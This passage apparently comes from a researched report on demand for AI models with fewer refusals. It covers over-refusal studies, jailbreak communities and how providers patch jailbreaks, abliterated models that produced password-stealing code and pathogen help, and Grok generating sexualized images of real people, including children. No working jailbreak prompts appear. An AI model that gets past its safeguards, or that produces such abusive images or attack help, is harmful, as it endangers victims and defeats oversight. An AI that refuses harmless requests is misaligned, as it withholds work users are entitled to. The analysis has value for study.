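Much of the gap comes from what Lin and colleagues counted as uncensored. The ten most downloaded models on their list include three general-purpose releases from Mistral and four from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J families. Those seven had about 73 million downloads. They were released with few or no safeguards, rather than having them removed later. Programmers and researchers used them for many kinds of work, often because they were free and released early. Only one of the ten, Pygmalion-6b, is known mainly as a role-play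 model, and it had 3 million downloads.

Without those seven, the total falls to about 107 million, still two and a half times the smaller count. Other general-purpose models probably explain part of the remainder, since 25 models on the list had more than a million downloads each. Classification errors may also explain some of it. Lin and colleagues trained their classifier on about 2,400 labelled models, using each model's description, parent models and training data. It was about 99% accurate on the labelled models, but it misclassified Llama 3.2 1B, a safety-trained Meta model, as uncensored because the model's description included a warning about risks. Misclassifying one popular model can add millions of downloads to the total.

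The smaller count has errors in both directions. Sokhansanj also searched for "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", and a model made for role-play may still have all its safeguards. His search would miss an altered model whose maker used none of his terms. Hugging Face gave no download figures for 837 of the repositories, but if those resembled the rest, they would add fewer than 5 million downloads. The 43 million figure is the better starting point for estimating demand for models without safeguards, because he was looking for altered models.

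As with Stable Diffusion and Dolphin, neither total is a number of people. Someone who rents servers may download the same model again for each new one, and an enthusiast may try thirty models in a month, while a company may download a model once and serve thousands of customers. The counts also leave out copies from other sites, such as the millions of Dolphin downloads that Ollama lists. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that the most downloaded was a detector of explicit images. Software that screens uploads presumably fetches it repeatedly, so its rank doesn't show that it has the most users.

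File formats might have helped to separate home users from servers, but Sokhansanj's figures conflict. He counts 2.76 million downloads for GGUF, the usual format for home computers, but 9.2 million for a single account, mradermacher, and all seven of its models that he tested were GGUF files.

### What the models are for

Lin and colleagues also searched the models' tags and descriptions for their purposes. About 44% offered uncensored content in general. The most common specific purposes were sexual or other adult role-play (30%), sexual content (21%) and adult storytelling (20%), followed by unrestricted coding (7%), and hacking and medical questions (between 3 and 4% each). A model can have several purposes, and these figures cover only what makers advertise, which may differ from what users want.

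The labels are also an imperfect guide to what a model will do. When Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to a sample of the uncensored models, the models answered 89% of the malware requests but only 40% of the adult content requests.

Websites built on these models show a similar preference. Lin and colleagues identified 52 that ran on open-weight uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play, 15 uncensored chat, ten hacking help and eight adult storytelling, and some offered more than one. Two of the seven directories they searched list only adult chatbots, which inflates the share of adult sites. That share is still much higher than on GitHub, where 10a Labs classed under 6% of the applications it found as sexual role-play or storytelling. Lin and colleagues call adult role-play and storytelling "malicious services", so their totals for malicious use include a great deal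 of lawful fiction.

### Role-play on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets customers use hundreds of hosted models, open-weight and proprietary, through one account. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through it. They work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had paid for Dolphin's computing. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens on the service. Role-play made up about 52% of the open-weight traffic, and programming 15 to 20%.

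This is weaker evidence of enormous demand for unrestricted models than it first appears. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players prefer open models partly because content filters constrain them less, but their data contain nothing about refusals, and they did not see what users wrote.

The study uses categories that OpenRouter assigned automatically. OpenRouter takes a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and sends up to the first 1,000 characters of each to a Google service that sorts text by subject. "Role-play" combines Google's categories for role-playing games and adult material with several for creative dialogue. A game of Dungeons & Dragons, an argument with an imaginary Napoleon and a pornographic scene would all count as role-play. OpenRouter has had consistent categories only since May 2025, so the categorized data cover about half a year.

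Across open and proprietary models, nearly 60% of role-play tokens fell under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. If the same proportions held for open-weight models, adult role-play on them would make up less than 3% of all tokens on OpenRouter. This estimate is probably too low, because a story can turn sexual long after its first 1,000 characters and because OpenRouter samples only customers who agree to share data in exchange for a discount. People writing things they want to keep private have a reason to decline.

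Token counts also overstate the number of role-players. A hosted model usually has to process the whole conversation again before each reply, and OpenRouter counts both input and output tokens. If each exchange adds 400 tokens, a chat of 100 exchanges contains 40,000 tokens of text but generates about 2 million tokens of traffic. One role-player can produce as much traffic this way as 5,000 people who each ask a single short question.

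Many role-players use proprietary models, even though the developers can filter and monitor them. These models handled about 70% of role-play tokens in May 2025 and 42% late in the year. Some users may well have left to avoid refusals, but open-weight models also improved quickly that year, and role-play was among the cheaper uses on OpenRouter, which suggests that role-players care about price. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer with the most open-weight traffic, often got more than two-thirds of that traffic from role-play and casual chat, and its models are ordinary releases that nobody has uncensored.

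People who want to role-play therefore don't necessarily want a model without safeguards. Many of them, like the novelists Hartford had in mind, might be satisfied with an ordinary model that refuses somewhat less than others.

On 3 October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one model sold as uncensored among the 529 on OpenRouter. Customers there don't need their own hardware and can change models easily, so strong demand should have brought in more of these models. But the companies that run models for OpenRouter may have avoided them for fear of legal trouble, and his count may have missed role-play models whose makers don't use the word "uncensored". Aubakirova and colleagues point out that OpenRouter's records also leave out people who run small models at home.

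### How Chatbot Arena voters judge refusals

Most chatbot users never look for an uncensored model, but they do meet refusals. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a request, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined 49,938 of these contests, each with a single request. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with about 88% accuracy.

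He distinguished ethical refusals, where a model declines for reasons of safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals, where it lacks the information or ability. He also distinguished refusals from answers that begin with a warning.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
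| Answer with a technical warning | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

An ethical refusal won only 4% of the time against an ordinary answer, and a technical refusal won 13%. Answers with an ethical warning did at least as well as ordinary ones, so voters objected to not getting an answer rather than to being warned.

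Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because they seem to pass judgement on the user. That may be right, but the two kinds of refusal also respond to different requests. A model without internet access can only refuse to give today's gold price or make up a number, and a sensible voter might prefer the refusal. When a model refuses to tell a crude joke, the voter misses out on something the model could have provided. The gap between 8% and 16% may reflect this difference as much as any dislike of moralising.

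Refusals did better when the request was clearly harmful, such as one involving something illegal, and when they were longer and addressed what the user had asked. Voters were therefore somewhat more tolerant of the refusals most likely to protect other people. Voters also gave up nothing by voting, so their preference for answers over refusals doesn't show that they would cancel a subscription, buy a graphics card or put up with a weaker model to get those answers.

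Some demand may also be missing from the votes, because people who expect a refusal may not ask. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses data from the same site to model both which answers people prefer and whether they make risky requests at all.

Developers can make refusals less annoying without giving the help they want to withhold. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports an experiment in which people reacted worst to flat refusals and least badly to partial compliance, where the model gives some help but leaves out the harmful part. The kind of response explained about 22% of the variation in whether participants thought the chatbot had behaved ethically, while the user's intentions explained almost none.

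*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 70% of the refusals it examined gave ethical reasons, 23% gave no reason and only 1% cited a lack of ability. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons 92% of the time. Some of the irritation that drives people towards uncensored models may therefore come from how models refuse, which developers can change without loosening any rules.

### Whether people leave after a refusal

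Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer to measuring lost business. He used two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, to check whether people sent another message after the model's first reply.

People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, so simply comparing refused users with answered ones would mislead. Kireyev got around this by using the randomness in how models write, since the same model may answer a request once and refuse it another time. For example, two people asked Vicuna for the same slightly violent speech, of the kind gangsters give their younger brothers. Vicuna refused one of them, who left, and answered the other, who carried on. Kireyev matched many near-identical requests in this way and also adjusted statistically for the content and riskiness of all the requests. For Koala, an early open chat model, the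 gap between refused and answered users was 21 percentage points before adjustment and 3 after, too small to distinguish from zero.

He could make precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and data. In seven, a refusal made people 3 to 17 points less likely to continue. He found no clear effect in the other six. The largest effects were for GPT-4, and they shrank from 17.4 points for the March 2023 version to 13.4 for November 2023 and 9.8 for January 2024. The estimate for GPT-4.1 mini was practically zero.

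The reaction to refusals also depended on who was asking. A refusal by GPT-4o caused a drop of 7.6 points among ordinary WildChat users but 2.9 in a sample weighted towards risky requests. When people kept going after a refusal by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of their next messages were blank, which makes the model try again. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the request. People who badly want a forbidden answer may stay and argue, and those who leave may never have cared much about getting one.

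The method assumes that no unmeasured factor both makes refusals more likely and makes people leave. In six of the 13 cases, such a factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result, but the other seven are less robust. The strictest models are also the hardest to study. Llama 2-Chat 13B refused 68% of risky requests, and its refusals were so predictable that Kireyev had too few comparable answers to work with.

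He warns against applying his figures to consumer products, because both collections overrepresent enthusiasts and testers. He also did not measure whether people came back the next day. Someone who stops after a refusal may have gone to a rival, rephrased the request in a new chat or given up.

The results still allow a rough estimate. If 2.7% of first answers are ethical refusals, as in the Chatbot Arena data, and each makes the user 10 percentage points less likely to continue, refusals would cut short about 0.3% of conversations. A company would notice that, particularly if the same customers were refused repeatedly, but most of its users would hardly be affected.

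### Weak demand or demand held back

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026. If each of the 43 million downloads that Sokhansanj counted came from a different person who still used the model every week, they would equal 3.6% of that number, and the 179 million implied by the broader count would equal 15%. Both percentages are far too high as estimates of users, because the downloads built up over years and many were repeats or automated. If a typical user downloaded ten models, which is only a guess, 43 million downloads would mean about 4 million people, or 0.4%.

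Correcting for other omissions would raise the estimate. The download figures exclude Ollama and people who reach uncensored models through websites, and both counts predate Heretic, whose creator later claimed over 100 million downloads. A user base below 1% of ChatGPT's is a reasonable guess, but the data could also fit one several times larger.

A small share can mean that few people want such models, or that many do but find them too expensive, awkward or weak. For example, ten people might use an unrestricted model in each of two groups of 1,000 chatbot users. In the first group, those ten care a lot about refusals and the other 990 are content with their chatbots. In the second, another 290 would prefer an unrestricted model but won't buy the hardware, can't install the software or don't want worse answers. If those obstacles disappeared, the number of users would stay at ten in the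 first group and rise to 300 in the second.

The models that Sokhansanj found are harder to use than ChatGPT, which runs in a browser. Their most common size was about 8 billion weights, with files of about 16 gigabytes. That suits a good gaming graphics card, which most people don't own. Compressed versions need less memory, and some run on a phone, but a model of that size is still far weaker than the best hosted ones.

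Services that have already removed the obstacles can help tell the two explanations apart. Muah.AI is a website for erotic role-play, so its users need no special hardware or technical skill. Lin and colleagues put its active users at just over 14,000, from figures on its Discord server, and found 183 accounts that reported paying for it. Character.AI, which blocks pornographic conversations, had about 20 million users a month. The comparison is rough because Muah.AI is only one of dozens of such sites and far less well known than Character.AI. Muah.AI's basic service also ran on small Dolphin models, and GPT-4 was among the models available only with more expensive subscriptions, so quality may still have held it back.

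Role-play on OpenRouter points the other way. Proprietary models' share of that traffic fell 28 percentage points in about half a year, which shows how quickly some users switch once an alternative is good, cheap and easy to reach. They mostly switched to ordinary open-weight models, so they may have wanted better value, fewer interruptions or both.

The evidence suggests that few people want a model with no safeguards at all, while many more want fiction and role-play with less interference. It is uncertain how many of them would pay for it. The best test would be a hosted chatbot about as good and as cheap as ChatGPT that refused much less, because customers could avoid refusals without accepting a worse or more expensive product.

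## Jailbreak communities around hosted chatbots

Some people who want fewer refusals stay with ChatGPT or another hosted model and look for jailbreaks, prompts that get past its refusals. They do this even though anyone can download an uncensored model for free, which suggests they value something about the mainstream chatbot, perhaps its quality or convenience, more than complete freedom from refusals.

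### How jailbreaks spread

People began posting jailbreaks soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of those sites had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the busiest shared 36 across three Discord servers in 250 days.

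Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 clusters of similarly worded prompts, which they call "communities". More than 90% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters lasted 42 days and involved two accounts on average, while the 11 larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. The researchers suspect that people copied and varied the prompts that worked and quickly forgot the rest.

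Until August 2023, most jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, more than three-quarters appeared on websites such as FlowGPT, where visitors could find a jailbreak already packaged with a model. Members of one Discord group asked others to keep their prompts off public sites to avoid detection, and the prompts took 109 days to reach the websites.

The main Reddit forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. It had over 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025). Reddit cited only its Rule 8, which usually covers interfering with normal use of the site. At about the same time, X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026. Displaced Reddit users moved to Discord, which was already an important source of jailbreaks. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study that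 monitored several sites, found that 42.9% of its jailbreaks appeared first on Discord.

Even 229,000 members would be about 0.02% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2026. Joining a forum takes one click, and many members probably read without posting. Other people jailbreak chatbots without joining a forum.

Some jailbreakers now sell their work. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes research by Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats. Its researcher found that newcomers discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, promote them on X and sell them on Telegram.

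### Why people jailbreak

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. They approached the most active participants in public discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included machine-learning engineers, academics, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

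Most did it for fun or out of curiosity. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Some made a game of it, for example by trying to get a chatbot to explain how to raise the dead. Others liked the attention their posts got, and some worked in the field or hoped to. Many were also worried about the technology. One jailbroke models as a kind of protest, to show the public that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have them under control.

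None of the 28 participants said they wanted to do harm. But Inie and colleagues studied people who shared their results openly, and they defined the activity as non-malicious, so their study couldn't show how common malicious jailbreaking is.

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed more ordinary users, 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). Of those who answered the question about refusals, 58% had never been refused, while 28% (231 people) had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. That is about two-thirds of everyone who had been refused.

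Participants said they were exploring the chatbot's limits (129 people), entertaining themselves (121) or looking for specific information (120), and some gave more than one reason. One was writing a book and wanted a gory scene, and another was sure the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request.

About 36% of the adults Grosse and Ebert first screened used a chatbot weekly, so roughly one in ten UK adults had tried to get past a refusal. Far fewer people use uncensored models, probably less than 1% of the number who use ChatGPT. But the survey would count rewording a question once as jailbreaking, and it relies on people's memories.

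Some jailbreakers want intimacy. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) is a test for language models built from conversations with a social chatbot that users of a Korean forum had posted themselves. The users had been testing the chatbot, playing with it or steering it towards sex. Others treat the chatbot as an opponent. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) treats jailbreaking as resistance to social media accounts run by language models. Its example is a widely shared but unverified screenshot in which someone reveals that an apparently Russian account spreading falsehoods about the war in Ukraine is a chatbot. That person did not want to use the model, with or without restrictions.

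Others do intend harm. *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024), a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, covers jailbreaking by the far right. In June 2026, ZeroFox's *Flash Report* described discussions on criminal forums about jailbreaks for Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and offers on Telegram of jailbreaks for slightly older ones. ZeroFox, which sells security services, calls these jailbreaks "alleged", so some sellers may have been cheating their customers.

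### Why they don't use an uncensored model

People who jailbreak chatbots for the challenge have no use for an uncensored model, because it offers nothing to defeat. That explains much of why people jailbreak hosted chatbots when uncensored models are available. It doesn't explain the 120 people in the UK survey who wanted specific information, many of whom could presumably have got it from a model that doesn't refuse.

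Until the spring of 2023 there were hardly any unrestricted open-weight models to switch to. Inie and colleagues finished their interviews months before Hartford released WizardLM-Uncensored, so their participants weren't turning down a free alternative. There were plenty by the time of the UK survey, but Grosse and Ebert didn't ask whether people knew about them. Many probably didn't know, and most would have lacked the hardware to run a good one at home.

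Ignorance is a less likely explanation on FlowGPT, where anyone who uploaded a prompt had to choose which model it was for. The choices included Pygmalion, a role-play model with few restrictions. Even so, about 90% of the site's jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. People who had already moved to Pygmalion had little reason to write jailbreaks, so any collection of jailbreaks overstates the popularity of hosted models.

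The same bias can't explain why under 3% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-4, which was much stronger than GPT-3.5 and also refused requests. ChatGPT users had to pay for GPT-4. If capability had mattered most to these people, more of them would presumably have targeted it. They seem to have wanted the free chatbot they already used.

For occasional use, jailbreaking is also less work than switching to an uncensored model. Suppose, with invented figures, that installing an uncensored model and learning to use it takes three hours, and getting around a refusal takes ten minutes. Anyone who expects to get around fewer than 18 refusals then saves time by staying with the hosted chatbot. They would also get weaker answers from a small model at home.

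Criminals are a better test of how much capability matters, because they have strong reasons to avoid refusals and some have technical skill. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-criminals “Jailbreak” AI Chatbots For Malicious Ends* reported that the security company SlashNext had found that most tools sold as custom-built criminal chatbots, with the exception of one called WormGPT, only passed requests to jailbroken versions of public chatbots. The sellers may have found this cheaper than running their own model. ZeroFox reported that a Russian-speaking criminal was discussing Claude Fable 5 on a dark-web forum the day after its release. Such interest is harder to explain by cost alone, because uncensored models were abundant by 2026.

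Some users leave when another service offers much the same thing. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI users on Reddit, found them discussing other platforms and sharing tools members built to help people switch. As with AI Dungeon, users could take much of what they valued with them. Some may have left for reasons other than the filter.

The common view that jailbreakers value capability and convenience over freedom from refusals is roughly right for people who want answers. Convenience probably matters more to casual users, and capability more to criminals. The view is wrong about people who jailbreak for sport or as a protest, who may make up half of all jailbreakers or more.

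### How providers respond

The provider of a hosted model can block a jailbreak for every user at once and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that had been using them to translate and write social media posts.

A jailbreak prompt is also more likely to stop working once thousands of people share it, because it will eventually reach the provider, who can block it. An abliterated model stays just as useful however many people download it. Inie and colleagues noted that developers themselves used the collections that prominent jailbreakers published.

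Shen and colleagues measured what OpenAI achieved this way during 2023. They drew up 390 questions on subjects OpenAI's policies restricted and put them to three successive versions of GPT-3.5, with and without jailbreaks from the 11 larger clusters.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with a jailbreak, on average | Answered with the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
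| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

OpenAI made most of the jailbreaks useless while refusing these questions hardly any more often when people asked them directly (first column). The November version also refused to work out 1 + 1 when the sum came with an old jailbreak, which suggests that OpenAI had taught it to recognize the jailbreak prompts themselves. This defence was shallow, since slightly rewording the best jailbreak raised its success rate to as much as 86%.

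Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, compiled 2.2 million real conversations and found a similar pattern in the only large collection with dates that allowed comparison over time. The chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, while users' messages remained about as toxic as before. The researchers attribute the drop to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

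The timing doesn't match the findings of Shen and colleagues, who saw almost no improvement in the June version of GPT-3.5, but the two studies measured different things. Creo and colleagues counted any conversation with a toxic user message as an attempted jailbreak, which would include someone merely swearing at the chatbot. They also found that these attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversation, which fits the evidence that most people who share jailbreaks are amateurs.

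Jailbreaks have since become harder to find. In the *PrompTrend* tests, prompts from Discord worked only 2.8% of the time and those from Reddit 2.1%. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Testers could still break every model. Davies attributed the gains to developers' engineering effort, since more capable models weren't much more resistant.

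If a jailbreak takes seven hours, installing an uncensored model would be quicker even for a single refused request. Better defences on hosted models could therefore push the most determined users towards uncensored ones. But Davies found that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers may be concentrating on the worst harms, and a novelist or role-player who can get what they want in ten minutes has little reason to switch.

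Jailbreaks can relieve the pressure on a company to change its rules. Someone who tricks ChatGPT into writing a sex scene may keep subscribing, so OpenAI can keep its policy. A company that deliberately ignored such tricks would be loosening its safeguards in practice, but outsiders would find it hard to tell this from slow patching. Patching can also be slow for innocent reasons. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* points out that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer.

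Patching a jailbreak also does more damage to a model's usefulness when the jailbreak closely resembles legitimate work. In June 2026 the White House produced a report on a computer security jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2026) relayed the argument that the prompts had worked because they asked the model to defend software, and that Anthropic couldn't block them without making the model worse at fixing bugs. He feared that officials who didn't understand this would ban useful models. Here, pressure from government pushed the provider towards more refusals, to the detriment of customers with lawful uses.

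There seems to be no documented case of jailbreakers getting a company to loosen its rules. Ordinary complaints about mistaken refusals have had more effect. Many users of Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in November 2023, complained that it turned down harmless requests. When the company launched Claude 3 the following March, it conceded that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and said the new ones were much less likely to decline borderline requests. Anthropic presented this as an improvement in the models' understanding of requests, not as a change in what it allowed.

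## Companies that sell fewer refusals: Venice, Abliteration.ai, xAI and OpenAI

People who wanted fewer refusals have mostly had to accept a weaker model, an awkward setup, or a jailbreak that might soon stop working. Several companies now let them avoid these problems by hosting models that refuse very little. But the forecast will hold only if the large developers also notice these customers and loosen their own models to keep or win them.

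### Venice

Venice, which opened in May 2024, runs a chatbot on its website and sells programmers access to the models behind it. Its founder, Erik Voorhees, who had earlier started a cryptocurrency exchange, provided its first funding. Blockworks' *Venice Token Token Transparency Filing* describes a private, uncensored service that stores prompts on the user's device and charges $18 a month for a Pro subscription.

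Venice commissioned a model from Eric Hartford, the creator of Dolphin. He started from a Mistral model with 24 billion weights and altered it with both fine-tuning and the kind of edit behind abliteration. Venice reports that the result refused 2.2% of requests in the company's own tests. The weights are public, and 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face. Venice was therefore charging customers to run a model they could download for free. It also sells a version of GLM 4.7 Flash, a Chinese model, altered with the free tool Heretic.

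In early 2026 Venice charged programmers $0.20 per million input tokens for its general uncensored model and $0.50 for one meant for role-play. A role-play chat of 100 exchanges, which generates about 2 million tokens of traffic, would cost about a dollar at the role-play price. 10a Labs found at least one clone of the criminal chatbot WormGPT among the 77 GitHub projects that use Venice's service or its Dolphin model.

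Unlike Hartford's early projects, which ran on a grant, Venice has to cover its costs. Blockworks reports that it became profitable in the first quarter of 2026, with revenue running at more than $70 million a year. In July it raised $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Cryptoast's *Venice.AI lève 65 millions de dollars et devient une nouvelle licorne IA* reports that Venice has 3.5 million registered users and processes 1.3 trillion tokens a month.

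If all $70 million came from $18 monthly subscriptions, there would be about 324,000 subscribers. The real number is probably lower, since programmers contribute some of the revenue. The 3.5 million registered users equal 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and many of those 3.5 million may have signed up once and never returned. These figures fit the earlier guess that uncensored models have less than 1% as many users as ChatGPT.

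Even that may overstate how many people pay Venice to avoid refusals. Its catalogue of 144 models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini, and Venice can't remove the safety training from those. Some customers presumably came for the privacy. Others came through cryptocurrency, because Venice issues a token that holders can lock up in return for credit to use its models. The company has shown that selling privacy and few refusals together can make money, but nobody outside it can say how much of that money comes from the few refusals.

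### Abliteration.ai

Abliteration.ai, founded in Palo Alto in 2025, sells mainly to people who test computer security. At the end of August 2026 it launched an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai had held back the weights for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai accepted this delay even though competition is supposed to erode such developer controls. Once the weights were released, it could not control what other people did to them.

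Abliteration.ai's intended customers include red teams, which attack their own organization's systems before someone else does. A red team may need working attack code, which mainstream models often won't write. One of the founders, who goes by Devon, wants defenders to be able to "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which cites a TechCrunch report. The company's homepage, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, also addresses content moderators, machine-learning researchers and defense contractors. Programmers can switch from OpenAI by changing the web address and access key in their code. The search terms embedded in the page include "claude refused prompt alternative", so the company hopes to reach people just after a refusal.

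Its timing was good. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

An Abliteration.ai spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and the company told TechCrunch it was working on preventing violence. Beyond that, customers set their own rules with Policy Gateway, which can allow, refuse, rewrite or redact a request, or pass it to a person. This is close to Hartford's proposal to leave alignment to service providers, and it has the same weakness, because someone who signs up alone to write malware has no reason to set any rules.

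TechCrunch tested the service and got Python code for stealing passwords saved in Chrome and help cultivating a dangerous pathogen. Wright (2026) reports both results in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* but doesn't say whether either answer was any good. The company had no robust identity checks, so it couldn't reliably tell the defenders it advertises to from other users.

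According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), the company keeps the altered weights to itself and sells only access. It could therefore cut off abusive customers, but by default it promises to keep no record of what customers write. Customers with secrets value that promise, but it also makes abuse hard to investigate.

The loss of capability appears modest. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) reports the company's own tests, in which the altered GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a set of problems about software vulnerabilities. Closed models such as GPT-5.5, no longer OpenAI's newest, still led on some tests. In November the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #193* that GLM-5.3 had compromised the Firefox browser. A security tester who moves to an altered GLM-5.3 therefore gives up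 much less capability than people who left ChatGPT for WizardLM-Uncensored in 2023.

Other sellers soon appeared. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one model sold as uncensored on OpenRouter. A year later AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offered altered versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from several competing hosts, with automatic switching between them. Companies that run models have evidently become less nervous about altered ones. The listings don't include customer numbers, and Abliteration.ai doesn't seem to have published its customer numbers or revenue either. Some security firms find the product useful for advanced testing, while others would rather fine-tune a model themselves.

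The market is hard to serve safely because attackers want the same help with vulnerabilities as defenders do. In October, both had urgent reasons to seek it after researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. Some businesses and governments took their sites offline while they installed the fix. On 23 October, the same week, Abliteration.ai launched a cheaper model based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and recommended it to "defenders", though it had no way of selling only to them.

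Anthropic had tested the same possibility a few weeks earlier by using abliteration and other techniques on GLM-5.3. The altered model complied with almost every dubious request its researchers tried. The company thought governments and criminals would probably use such models to do harm. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open weights look dangerous, but its result matches what others have found since 2023.

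### xAI and Grok

Grok is the closest so far to a hosted chatbot of mainstream quality that refuses much less than its competitors. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched it in November 2023, promising it would answer "spicy" questions that most other systems rejected. It is available inside Musk's social network, X, so hundreds of millions of people could try it without installing anything.

xAI loosened political content first. In July 2025 it gave Grok an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public replies on X. xAI apologized and withdrew the instruction. The embarrassment doesn't seem to have cost it much, because the US Defense Department announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the company the following week, alongside similar ones with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

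xAI then moved into sexual content, adding a flirtatious animated companion and an image generator with a "spicy" setting that summer. In December 2025 X introduced a button that let users edit any picture posted on the site by describing the change they wanted. Users began asking Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in these pictures. Grok often produced the images and posted them where the people pictured could see them.

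The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has been in a long legal fight with X, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 pictures and counted people in revealing clothes as well as nudes, so the total includes many images that would be legal in some places. Even a much lower number would be large compared with the usual traffic in such images.

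xAI's first response, on 9 January 2026, was to restrict image generation on X to paying subscribers. Critics pointed out that this turned the abuse into a paid feature. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. On 14 January X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. By then California's attorney general was also investigating.

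xAI didn't give up adult content altogether. Musk wrote that Grok should allow some nudity of imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film, but not of real ones. It thus kept the part that customers wanted and that had no identifiable victim, while regulators and public anger made it drop the part that did.

Grok supports the forecast less than its reputation suggests. xAI was not losing many customers over refusals when it chose to be permissive. It was a newcomer whose founder disliked what he called "woke" AI, and permissiveness was a way to stand out. This fits the prediction by Jagadeesan and colleagues that newcomers will take more risks, although their reason, that newcomers face less scrutiny, hardly applied to a company owned by Musk. Grok has also remained much smaller than ChatGPT. Its size is an imperfect measure of demand, because it started a year later and many people dislike its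 owner, but permissiveness plainly wasn't enough to draw most users away from a stricter rival.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI is a better test because it already had customers. In February 2025 it loosened its rules on controversial topics by revising the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under the new version, models should engage with politically and culturally sensitive questions without pushing an agenda, but they still may not give detailed instructions for building a bomb. Users had complained about lectures and evasions for two years. But Donald Trump had just returned to the White House, and his allies accused AI companies of political bias, so OpenAI had reasons to change its policy even if no customer had threatened to leave.

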